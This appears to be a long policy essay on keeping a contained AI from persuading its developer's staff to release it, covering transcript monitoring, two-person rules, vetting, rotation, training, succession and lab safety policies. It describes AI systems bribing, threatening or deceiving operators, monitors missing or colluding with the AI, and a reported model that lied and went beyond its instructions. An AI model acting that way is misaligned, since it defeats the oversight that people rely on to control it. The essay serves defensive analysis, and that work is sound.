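Someone who never talks to the AI should read the logs of its conversations with its operators. This reviewer hasn't grown fond of the AI, has no deadline that depends on its help, and can take a day to think about a message that an operator answered in a minute. The reviewer can also see patterns that no single operator could, such as the AI making the same small request to six different people.

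A busy company produces far more text than people can read, so another AI would have to read it first and pass on anything suspicious. Dassanayake and colleagues expect such a monitor to be best at catching bribes and threats, which are usually explicit. It would have more trouble with sound arguments, which look exactly like the help the company wants. It would have the most trouble with deception, because it can't notice that the AI has left out a crucial fact, for example, unless it knows that fact. A monitor weaker than the AI it watches may also miss subtle manipulation, while one that is equally capable might collude with it.

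False alarms are a problem even for a good monitor. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a real attempt, and the monitor catches 90% of attempts but also flags 1% of innocent conversations. Reviewers will see about 110 false alarms for every real attempt, and a reviewer who dismisses everything will be right more than 99% of the time. Airports have a similar problem with baggage scanners, and some use software that inserts fake images of weapons, which keeps the staff alert and measures how many they miss. A developer could similarly mix staged transcripts in with the real ones that reviewers check.

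Reviewers can be vulnerable too, because they read the same arguments as the operators. They don't need the power to grant access, so an AI that persuaded a reviewer could only get them to leave a conversation unreported. A second reviewer could catch some of these cases by rechecking a random sample of the conversations the first had dismissed.

There is little direct evidence on how well such reviews work. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a report from the American national laboratory PNNL, says that insiders at nuclear facilities are hard to detect because the signs are subtle and data are scarce. It describes AI tools that can watch around the clock as promising.

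The main drawback of reviewing staff conversations with the AI is the loss of privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their opinion of their boss, and staff who know that someone may read these conversations could move to a system the company doesn't monitor. The company can reduce this risk by keeping reviewers separate from managers and forbidding them to pass on anything unrelated to containment. It also has to review executives' conversations, since they have the most authority to give away.

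### The two-person rule

A two-person rule ensures that nobody can carry out a sensitive act alone. Suppose an operator has a 1 in 100 chance of giving in to any one attempt at persuasion. If the act needs two operators who decide independently, the chance that both give in is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. But people who hear the same argument don't decide independently. If an argument that persuades the first operator has a 1 in 2 chance of also persuading the second, the chance that both give in is 1/100 × 1/2, or 1 in 200, so the rule halves the risk instead of dividing it by 100.

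| Who has to approve | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| One operator | 1 in 100 |
| Two operators, with the second persuaded half the time | 1 in 200 |
| Three operators, with the second and third each persuaded half the time | 1 in 400 |
| Two independent operators, but the first can ask up to ten colleagues until one agrees | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two independent operators, with the second chosen by the system | 1 in 10,000 |

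These numbers are invented for illustration. Adding a third approver who is open to the same argument halves the risk again, while making the second approver independent cuts it to a fiftieth. The difference matters more if the AI can keep trying. After 100 separate attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 1% with two independent approvers and 39% with two who tend to agree.

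Whether two approvers judge a request independently depends mostly on how the company arranges their work, and only partly on their character. If both know only what the AI has told them about why it needs a network connection, a fact it leaves out will mislead both. The second approver should therefore see the system's own records and the case against the request, and preferably not the conversation in which the AI argued for it.

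An engineer whose project is late wants approval, and so does everyone else on the project, so the second approver should gain nothing from the project's success and lose nothing by refusing. The two approvers should also report to different managers, because an AI that persuades a shared manager may not need to persuade either of them.

The company should also stop people from asking different approvers until one agrees. The system can assign an approver at random and show any earlier refusal to whoever sees the request next. Otherwise, each additional approver makes it easier to find one who will agree.

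Obedience experiments support the two-person rule, because people were much more likely to refuse an order when others refused too. But some medical teams followed a wrong order together, so the second person has to feel free to disagree. The rule also fails if both people want to break it.

Executives are the hardest people to restrict because a chief executive can override a written policy with one email. Software therefore has to enforce the rule. Threshold cryptography does this by splitting a digital key among several people, so the key works only when a set number of them take part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this technique among the level 3 measures for protecting software, and a developer could apply it to commands that change an AI's restrictions. Because an executive could still threaten to fire the other approvers, at least one of them should report to someone the executive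 can't fire.

The rule should apply only to loosening restrictions. Anyone on duty should be able to act alone to tighten them or shut the AI down, because doing so by mistake would only lose some work, while a mistaken release may be permanent.

Requiring two approvals slows work, and it can fail when companies require them for too many requests. Someone who has to approve 50 requests a day will soon stop reading them, which makes the second signature worthless. If a company requires two approvals only for major permissions, someone also has to check regularly what the minor ones add up to. The AI could end up with far more access than anyone would have granted at once, without any single approval looking like release.

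### Screening, and checking again

Babcock and colleagues warned that an employee might release an AI for ideological reasons. They thought a developer could screen and train staff carefully, since only a few people need to deal with the AI directly. But the AI would direct all its efforts at those few people, who could face "extremely clever trickery".

Screening new staff isn't enough. Martin and Mercer say that most known insiders began to cause harm only after joining. A background check can find debts, convictions and false claims on a CV, but it can't predict later events such as a divorce or a missed promotion.

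Nuclear employers check their staff repeatedly. The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers people with access to nuclear weapons and the most dangerous materials. Each year, they need a supervisor's review, a medical assessment that covers mental health, a management evaluation and a security review. They take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and they may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before work. They must also report worrying behaviour in colleagues. A supervisor who doubts somebody's reliability must immediately take that person off sensitive duties as a precaution.

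The American armed forces run a similar programme for people who work with nuclear weapons. Between 1975 and 1990, it removed roughly 3% to 5% of its members each year, often for drug or alcohol abuse. They had all passed the initial screening, which is a good argument for continued checks. The figures don't show how many thefts or acts of sabotage the programme prevented, because nobody ran a comparison without it. Most of those removed were probably unreliable rather than disloyal.

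An AI developer could copy the yearly review and the quick, temporary removal from duty. Reviewers should also ask how the person gets on with the AI. RAND's level 4 requires staff to report relationships that might expose them to coercion, and an operator who confides in a model every evening has such a relationship.

Ideology is harder to screen for, because many honest applicants worry about the welfare of AI systems. An interviewer could ask applicants what they would do if they became convinced that the company was treating a model wrongly and their managers wouldn't listen, rather than asking about their views. Their answers may not predict their behaviour, but new staff would at least learn from the question that there is an approved way to object.

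These measures cost money and reduce goodwill. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends that AI companies employ security officers who are experts in vetting, and that government agencies share intelligence about insider threats with them. RAND's experts strongly disagreed about whether the more intrusive measures justify the damage to productivity and company culture. At level 5, only people with security clearance or equivalent vetting could work on the most sensitive material, which would usually exclude foreign staff. That would be a serious loss to American AI companies, which employ many researchers from abroad.

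### Rotation

Moving operators to other work after a few months limits how attached they can become to an AI and how much it can learn about them. But it also exposes more people to the AI, and one of them may be unusually easy to persuade. Which effect is larger depends on whether people are more likely to give in early or after long contact.

Suppose an operator's risk of giving in to the AI grows with familiarity, from 0.1% in the first month to 0.2% in the second, and so on up to 1.2% in the twelfth. One operator who stays for the whole year then has about a 7.5% chance of giving in. If four operators serve three months each, the chance that any of them gives in is 2.4%. Now suppose newcomers are the most vulnerable, with a risk of 1% in their first month and 0.1% in every later month. The single operator's risk for the year is then 2.1%, and the combined risk for the four is 4.7%.

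Nobody knows whether operators are more vulnerable when they are new or after long contact with the AI. People who texted an AI for a week came to trust it, which supports the idea that long contact is riskier, but many participants in other experiments agreed to things after a single short conversation. A sensible compromise would be to train operators long enough before their first shift to make them less vulnerable, and then keep their postings short.

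Rotation has another advantage that doesn't depend on these numbers. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, misuse is more likely to come to light when one person takes over another's duties. Compulsory holidays work in the same way. An operator who has been dismissing real alarms can't easily continue during a two-week holiday, because a colleague will be handling the alarms.

The drawback of replacing operators is that the company loses their experience. An operator who has watched a model for a year may notice a slight change in its behaviour that a newcomer would miss. The company can keep some of this knowledge by moving experienced operators into transcript review, as long as they no longer talk to the AI and don't review their own old conversations. They could still be attached to the AI, so they shouldn't be the only reviewers.

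### Training people to resist, and getting them to report

Dassanayake and colleagues suggest teaching staff not to trust the AI, to ask for the other side of an argument, and to discuss any decision about its access with coworkers and superiors. Staff would also learn not to share compromising information with it. Employees could tell the company if they were in financial difficulty, which would make a bribe less tempting and let the company help.

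The measured effects of training vary widely. In the phone experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues, the strongest warning more than halved the share of people who gave away sensitive information. Training has worked much less well in real workplaces. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego sent ten fake phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of its health system over eight months. Training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average, and people who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than others. Most employees spent very little time on the training material.

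The role-players knew why they were there and had just read the warning, while the health workers were busy with other things. This suggests that a reminder at the moment of decision would help more than a yearly course. For example, before an operator grants network access, the approval screen could show in plain words what the AI could do with that access and include a field for naming who else has checked the request. The reminder would also become less effective if it appeared 50 times a day.

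Training people to spot manipulation has a weakness, because an AI may be able to persuade them with true and relevant facts. The training can also make them overconfident, and the gatekeepers in the AI-box games were already too confident before they played. A useful habit is never to grant a permission during the conversation in which the AI asks for it, since this doesn't require anyone to recognise manipulation. SoundLogic, who released the "AI" in one of those games, changed his mind after some thought, so an overnight delay would have prevented the release.

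Operators also need to report an AI's attempts to recruit them, including those that nearly worked. RAND places whistleblower protection at level 2, among the less demanding measures. American pilots can report their unintentional mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator then generally waives the penalty. An AI developer could likewise promise that nobody will suffer for reporting that an AI asked for something improper, or that they gave it access by mistake.

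This promise would also weaken blackmail. Aldrich Ames's handler could draw him in further partly because Ames could no longer go to his employer. An operator who has bent a rule for an AI is in the same position if admitting it means losing the job. If the operator can admit it and keep the job, the AI has little to threaten them with. The promise shouldn't cover deliberate release, since an accomplice could otherwise release the AI, confess, and keep the job.

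Government staff rarely reported one another, but people should find it easier to report a machine than a friend. Some will still feel disloyal, or foolish for having taken a chatbot seriously. Others won't know what is worth reporting, because a helpful AI asks for permissions all the time. If no reports arrive, the company can't tell whether the AI hasn't tried to recruit anyone or staff are keeping quiet. It can find out by staging improper requests and counting how many staff report them, without naming those who don't.

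### Testing the defences together

Each of these measures may work in theory but fail in combination, for instance if operators stop checking requests because they assume the reviewers will. Dassanayake and colleagues propose a test before a company starts using a new model internally. One team trains a stand-in model to manipulate people, and volunteers then do realistic tasks with it while the defences are running. The volunteers have to be at least as easy to manipulate as the company's most susceptible employee, or the test will understate the risk. Testing blackmail or bribery on volunteers may be unethical, so another AI would probably have to play the target, though its reactions may not resemble a frightened person's.

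A developer might instead try to show that the model is too weak at manipulation to need such defences. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest an example threshold of 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. This would take about 4,600 attempts without a success, so a developer would probably have to rely on paid volunteers.

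## Keeping containment in force when the people change

Operators who have learned to handle a contained AI eventually leave, and their successors take over the authority to release it. These successors usually inherit a restriction without having heard the arguments for it. If the restriction works, nothing goes wrong, so after a few quiet years it can look like a needless burden.

Successors may also face pressures that their predecessors didn't. According to Anthropic's *Announcements* page, the company began presenting itself to investors in November 2026, before selling shares to the public. The new shareholders will have had no part in deciding how Anthropic restricts its models, and some will care mainly about what the restrictions cost. Turnover also gives an AI seeking release new people to persuade. An attacker can also try to choose the successor, as the takeover of XZ Utils showed.

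Inherited commitments can disappear without any manipulation. Anthropic's original safety policy of 2023 committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, less than two and a half years later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, wasn't at Anthropic when it made its earlier commitments. Karnofsky argued for the change even though he knew the reasons for those commitments, having publicly recommended similar ones before he joined.

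### How small risks add up

Suppose that *n* people hold the power to release an AI one after another, and that each has the same chance *p* of wrongly using it. The chance that any one of them holds out is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one releases the AI is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If release takes two people, *p* is the chance that both people in a pair give in. The table gives the result for 100 successive people or pairs, using invented risks.

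| Assumption | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| Each person has a 1 in 100 chance of giving in | 63% |
| Each pair has a 1 in 200 chance, because the two tend to agree | 39% |
| Each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance, because the two decide independently | 1% |
| The risk starts at 1 in 100 and falls by 5% with each successor, as the organisation learns | 18% |
| The risk starts at 1 in 100 and rises by 1% with each successor, as the AI learns | 82% |

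If a company always has 20 people who can each loosen an important restriction, and they stay for two years on average, the hundredth will arrive after about eight years.

The first three rows assume that all successors are equally easy to persuade, that one successor's decision has no bearing on the next, and that nobody learns anything from a failed attempt. Detection can also cut the risk sharply. Suppose colleagues spot a share *d* of the failed attempts, and the developer responds to the first one they spot by retraining or retiring the model, which ends the campaign. Over a long series of successors, the chance of release is then

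*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

Each person the AI tries to recruit is assumed to have a 1 in 100 chance of being persuaded. If it keeps trying new people, its chance of recruiting one before colleagues spot a failed attempt is 9% if they spot one failure in ten, and 2% if they spot half. These figures only hold if retraining then stops the attempts and the next model doesn't start them again.

Nobody knows the true value of *p* either. If there is an even chance that every successor has a 2% risk or that none has any, the average is still 1%, but the cumulative risk over 100 successors is 43% instead of 63%. A long run of refusals should be somewhat reassuring, because it makes the lower risk more likely, but less so when the developer has just introduced a more persuasive model. Few models stay in service long enough to meet 100 successors, so the formula better describes a restriction that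 has to outlast many models than it does one AI's campaign.

### Conditions for release, written in advance

Before anyone presses them to release the AI, operators can decide what would justify it. For each important restriction, they would record why it exists, what evidence would make it unnecessary, and who must confirm that evidence. A successor could then check an argument for release against the original reasons.

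AI companies already do something like this when deciding whether to launch models. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, staff document why they consider a model's remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Doing the same for each restriction on a contained AI would be a small extension, but this is an inference from these policies, and OpenAI has not proposed it.

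Conditions are only useful if a successor can tell whether the AI has met them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until it had more evidence of alignment. The company didn't publish how much evidence would be enough. The staff who imposed the hold may have a good idea of how much they wanted, but a successor under pressure could decide that almost any improvement was sufficient.

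The same announcement includes a rule that is much harder to argue around. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises a top-priority alert about a model, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. Newcomers can apply this rule without understanding its whole history, because they should pause if they are still unsure.

Precise conditions go out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company used to set specific controls for each level of AI capability but found this too rigid for future models. The company now prefers to ask what a strong argument for safety would look like. This makes sense for a technology that changes every few months, but an AI that is good at persuasion is also likely to be good at producing strong arguments. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. It expects that AI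 systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that people will then have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

Competition is the most obvious reason a company could give for dropping its existing conditions. Anthropic now lists what it will do alone separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the second list unilaterally. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards.

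Each of these exceptions is reasonable, since holding back one model does little good if an equivalent is already available. But they also give every successor a respectable reason to loosen restrictions, much as Sotala feared when writing about competitive pressure. An AI could encourage this without lying, by keeping its managers well informed about what rivals were doing. A better condition would require someone other than the AI to establish what the rival has released, and would allow lifting only the restrictions that the release has made pointless.

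### Delays, supermajorities and an outside veto

Constitutions commonly make important rules harder to change than ordinary ones. Sweden's parliament normally has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so a temporary majority can't change the constitution by itself. No AI company seems to have proposed such a procedure for ending containment, so the case for one relies on an analogy with politics.

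The persuasion experiments provide some support for a delay between two board votes. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of AI's effect on opinions had faded after a month. In their 2026 studies, most of the effect had faded after about ten months. Waiting several months before the second vote would give a persuaded board time to change its mind. The delay would help much less if directors kept talking to the AI, so they should avoid discussing the proposal with it until after the second vote.

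Requiring a supermajority to approve release increases the number of people an AI has to persuade. On a board of nine, a simple majority is five and a three-quarters majority is seven, so three sceptical directors could block release. As with the two-person rule, the extra votes add little protection if everyone has the same information or defers to the same person. Repealing the supermajority rule also has to require a supermajority, or five directors could repeal it and then release the AI.

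The strongest version of this idea gives a veto to people outside the company. Anthropic itself says third parties should probably judge whether each leading developer's safety arguments are good enough, which is close to a veto. Outsiders would know less about the model than the staff do, and it might persuade them too. But they wouldn't work with it every day, and their pay needn't depend on its success.

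Anthropic also has a body with a limited veto, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally make the final decision on a risk report. The board and the Trust must also approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers are creating. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a report and to approve the reviewers.

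The Trust has less power over the policy itself. The board approves changes "in consultation with" the Trust, so a future board that wanted fewer restrictions would have to explain itself to the Trust but wouldn't need its permission. Under the same procedure, the board could remove the Trust's veto even if the Trust objected. An outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one or Anthropic heavily redacts a report on a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a very high bar.

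### What newcomers learn, and from whom

A new operator should learn how the AI has tried to persuade people before. This is an inference from fields such as aviation, where pilots study other people's accidents and near misses. Some evidence suggests that such study would also help against persuasion. The OpenJS Foundation recognised a suspicious approach partly because people had just read about XZ Utils, and an anonymous gatekeeper in the AI-box games thought that reading about earlier games had helped him hold out.

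The existing practice most similar to a record for new operators is public reporting. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose cases of models behaving against their developers' intentions, and came with six reports from the previous six months. A record for new operators would have to include smaller incidents, such as a model asking several people for the same permission.

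The record should describe each request, the tactic and the outcome without reproducing the message in full, because a message that nearly persuaded the last operator may persuade the next one. Including requests that turned out to be innocent would help newcomers learn to tell them from manipulative ones. The AI should not be able to edit the record.

The AI also shouldn't help to choose, train or brief the people who will decide on its release. This too is an inference, drawn from the rule that one side in a lawsuit may not privately brief the judge. Anthropic warns in its policy of a related danger, that an AI used throughout a company might manipulate how the developer trains and deploys later AI systems, as well as the evidence about their safety. The policy doesn't discuss the choice of later human managers, but an AI could influence that choice more easily, for instance by ranking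 job applicants or summarising a candidate's record.

Companies would find this measure difficult to follow because their staff use AI for much of their reading and writing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its own models. That use is fairly safe, since the review is separate and labelled as Claude's, and it is useful for an AI to find a flaw in the argument for its own safety. It would be more worrying if a new director knew about the risks only from a summary that Claude had written.

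A company could limit the ban to posts with authority over important restrictions. People would write the briefings for those posts, and at least one of the writers should oppose loosening the restrictions. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) suggests that an institution run by AI could guard against drifting from its original values by restoring several copies of an early system, informing each copy in a different way, and seeing whether they agree. A company could similarly brief incoming directors separately, from different sources, before they discuss the question together. If they reach opposite conclusions, the briefings are probably shaping their views more than the evidence is.

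### How OpenAI's decisions held up

At OpenAI, one safety-minded authority has collapsed under pressure, and one safety decision has held so far. Neither case involved an AI persuading anyone, but both are useful tests of the measures above.

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. The board had full legal authority to do this. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

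The dispute wasn't about containment. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded that concerns about product safety hadn't led to Altman's dismissal. Employees had ordinary reasons to want him back, including loyalty and a planned sale of their shares. But the same pressure would work as well against a board that refused to release an AI. If most of the staff came to believe a model deserved its freedom, as some users of GPT-4o did, they could threaten to leave until the board gave in.

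A supermajority rule wouldn't have protected the directors, because the staff needed them to leave more than they needed their votes. A waiting period wouldn't have helped much either if employees had started leaving during it. Written reasons might have helped more, because the board told staff very little about why it had acted, which left them to judge the decision mainly by what they stood to lose. An outside regulator would be harder to pressure in this way, since it can keep working after a company's staff resign.

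The second test came in September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in working without human help. OpenAI gave up a valuable product because of its own tests.

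This is good evidence that a company's internal standards can survive commercial pressure. In August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, to strengthen its safeguards. But the people who made these decisions had helped build the process, and they acted soon after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. It will be harder for new managers to delay a product because of a standard they didn't write, several years after anything last went wrong. Shelving a product also doesn't contain the model, since staff may still use it inside the company.

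### Company policies and the law

A company's safety policy binds its future leaders only until they rewrite it. Anthropic lists eight versions of its policy up to May 2026 and added a ninth in July. Most of the changes were small, some gave the Trust more power, and Anthropic published them. But a successor who wanted to weaken the policy could use the same procedure.

None of the three leading American developers has a policy that specifically covers an AI recruiting the company's own staff. Google comes close in two places. It tracks models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, but both Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2026), class this as misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. Google also tracks models that can understand their situation and get around basic oversight well enough that it can't rule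 out their undermining human control. Persuading staff would be one way to do that, although Google doesn't mention it. More generally, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's policy, calls the governance section thin and says that the company still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2025. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the company's explanation that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. OpenAI included manipulation again in its May 2026 governance framework, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements, but described its approach as exploratory. The company thinks monitoring a model after launch may work better than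 testing it beforehand. Monitoring after launch is sensible for election interference, but it comes too late if the model's targets are the staff who are testing it.

The same document has a separate category for loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer's restrictions or committing what would be extortion if a human did it. This could cover an AI that blackmailed an engineer. OpenAI also screens and trains its staff against insider threats and requires several approvals for access to the weights of unreleased models.

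Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for a model's ability to persuade people, but it recommends that the industry provide evidence that models don't tend to deceive or manipulate their users, who would include staff. For AI that can automate research, it also recommends controls on what employees can do, "up to and including the company's CEO". Such controls would help with executives who can overrule everyone else, but Anthropic presents them as a goal for the whole industry and doesn't promise to achieve it alone. Earlier, in 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to no longer cover sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the particular risks the standard addressed.

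Laws are harder for a company's future leaders to change. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks, and its definition includes targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", who could plausibly include the head of an AI company. OpenAI's summary of the risk mentions influence operations, elections and public opinion, but not these decision-makers.

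California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Successors can therefore still drop a restriction, but it is harder for them to do so quietly. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law also protects employees who work on such risks from retaliation for reporting them.

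New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Audits could be especially useful after a change of management, because an auditor who returns each year can compare what the new managers do with what their predecessors promised.

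| Policy or law | Treatment of manipulation | Provision most relevant to an AI persuading its developer's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Google | An exploratory level for misuse by people | A separate level for models that might undermine human control |
| OpenAI | Exploratory, mainly monitored after launch | Loss of control, including extortion by a model |
| Anthropic | No separate threshold | Evidence that models don't deceive or manipulate users |
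| EU code of practice | One of four named risks | Manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers |
| California's SB 53 | No separate category | Reports of a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls |

These provisions mostly concern deception, extortion or very large harms. If an AI openly persuaded a new chief executive that it deserved more freedom, using only true statements, the company might have nothing to report until it changed its safety framework. That may be right, since few people would want the law to restrict which arguments an executive can listen to. Protection in such a case therefore has to come from the rules for deciding whether to give the AI more freedom, rather than from the rules on reporting incidents.

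A state law can still bind an AI developer after its management changes, but a new government in Washington may override it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) discussed a leaked draft of a federal bill by Anthropic that would have overridden a good deal of state law on AI. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. Developers also lobby for more oversight. OpenAI, for example, has supported two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

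### When the restriction itself is a mistake

The main objection to binding successors is that they may know better. People who write a rule for an AI they have barely tested will get some things wrong, and making the rule hard to change will preserve their errors. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar tradeoff on a much larger scale, where stable institutions might be essential for democracy to survive in the long run but could be disastrous if they preserved badly chosen and inflexible values.

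Anthropic's policy provides two modest examples. Its first version required a full set of tests every three months. The company found that teams were spending time running tests that they could have spent improving them, so it changed the interval to six months. It also decided that a model could reach an early threshold for copying itself and adapting without needing stronger safeguards. If each correction had needed a supermajority and two votes a year apart, staff would have spent much longer following rules they knew were wrong.

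Mistakes about containment itself could be far more serious. If the AI is safe, keeping it confined may deprive people of medicines and other benefits for no reason. If it has moral claims, confinement may wrong it every day. In that case, the activists who want to free it would be right, and a procedure designed to resist persuasion would make it harder for anyone to listen to them. The possibility that the AI is manipulating its supporters doesn't show that they are wrong, because that possibility would exist even if they were right.

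It would be better to allow the restrictions to be amended, but only slowly and on evidence that the AI doesn't control. Anyone with a serious case should be able to start the process by identifying which of the original reasons for the restrictions no longer holds. Independent researchers would then test that claim. A panel of people who had never talked to the AI could examine the results, which would show whether the evidence persuades people when the AI isn't presenting it. This procedure combines several ideas from other fields, and nobody has tested it on a real containment decision.

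If the panel agreed, the developer would first loosen a restriction it could restore, such as access to one network, and watch what happened for a fixed period. This trial would give investigators new evidence at limited risk, though good behaviour wouldn't prove that the AI was safe. The developer would publish the weights last, if at all.

The process also needs deadlines. Otherwise, officials who fear blame could keep an AI contained forever by never reaching a decision. Successors would have to review each restriction by a fixed date, which would require them to learn why it exists. The restriction should stay in force until they vote to change it, and they would have to publish their reasons whether they changed it or kept it.

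Moral claims need somewhat different treatment, because an AI may be both the main witness to its own experience and the one with most to gain from being believed. A company could appoint someone to argue for the AI's interests, so that those interests would be considered even if the AI was forbidden to campaign for its own release. Many improvements in its treatment wouldn't loosen containment. If the evidence suggested that running the model in confinement harmed it, the developer could stop running it and keep the weights until people understood the question better. Someone who believes that switching an AI off is like killing it won't accept this, but it leaves more choices open than deleting or releasing the model would.

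Delaying release would still slow some scientific work, though most of a contained AI's scientific benefits needn't wait for it. If the AI really was safe, that time would have been lost to checking. But people can still lift an unnecessary restriction a year late, whereas once others have copies of a dangerous model's weights, nobody can recall it.
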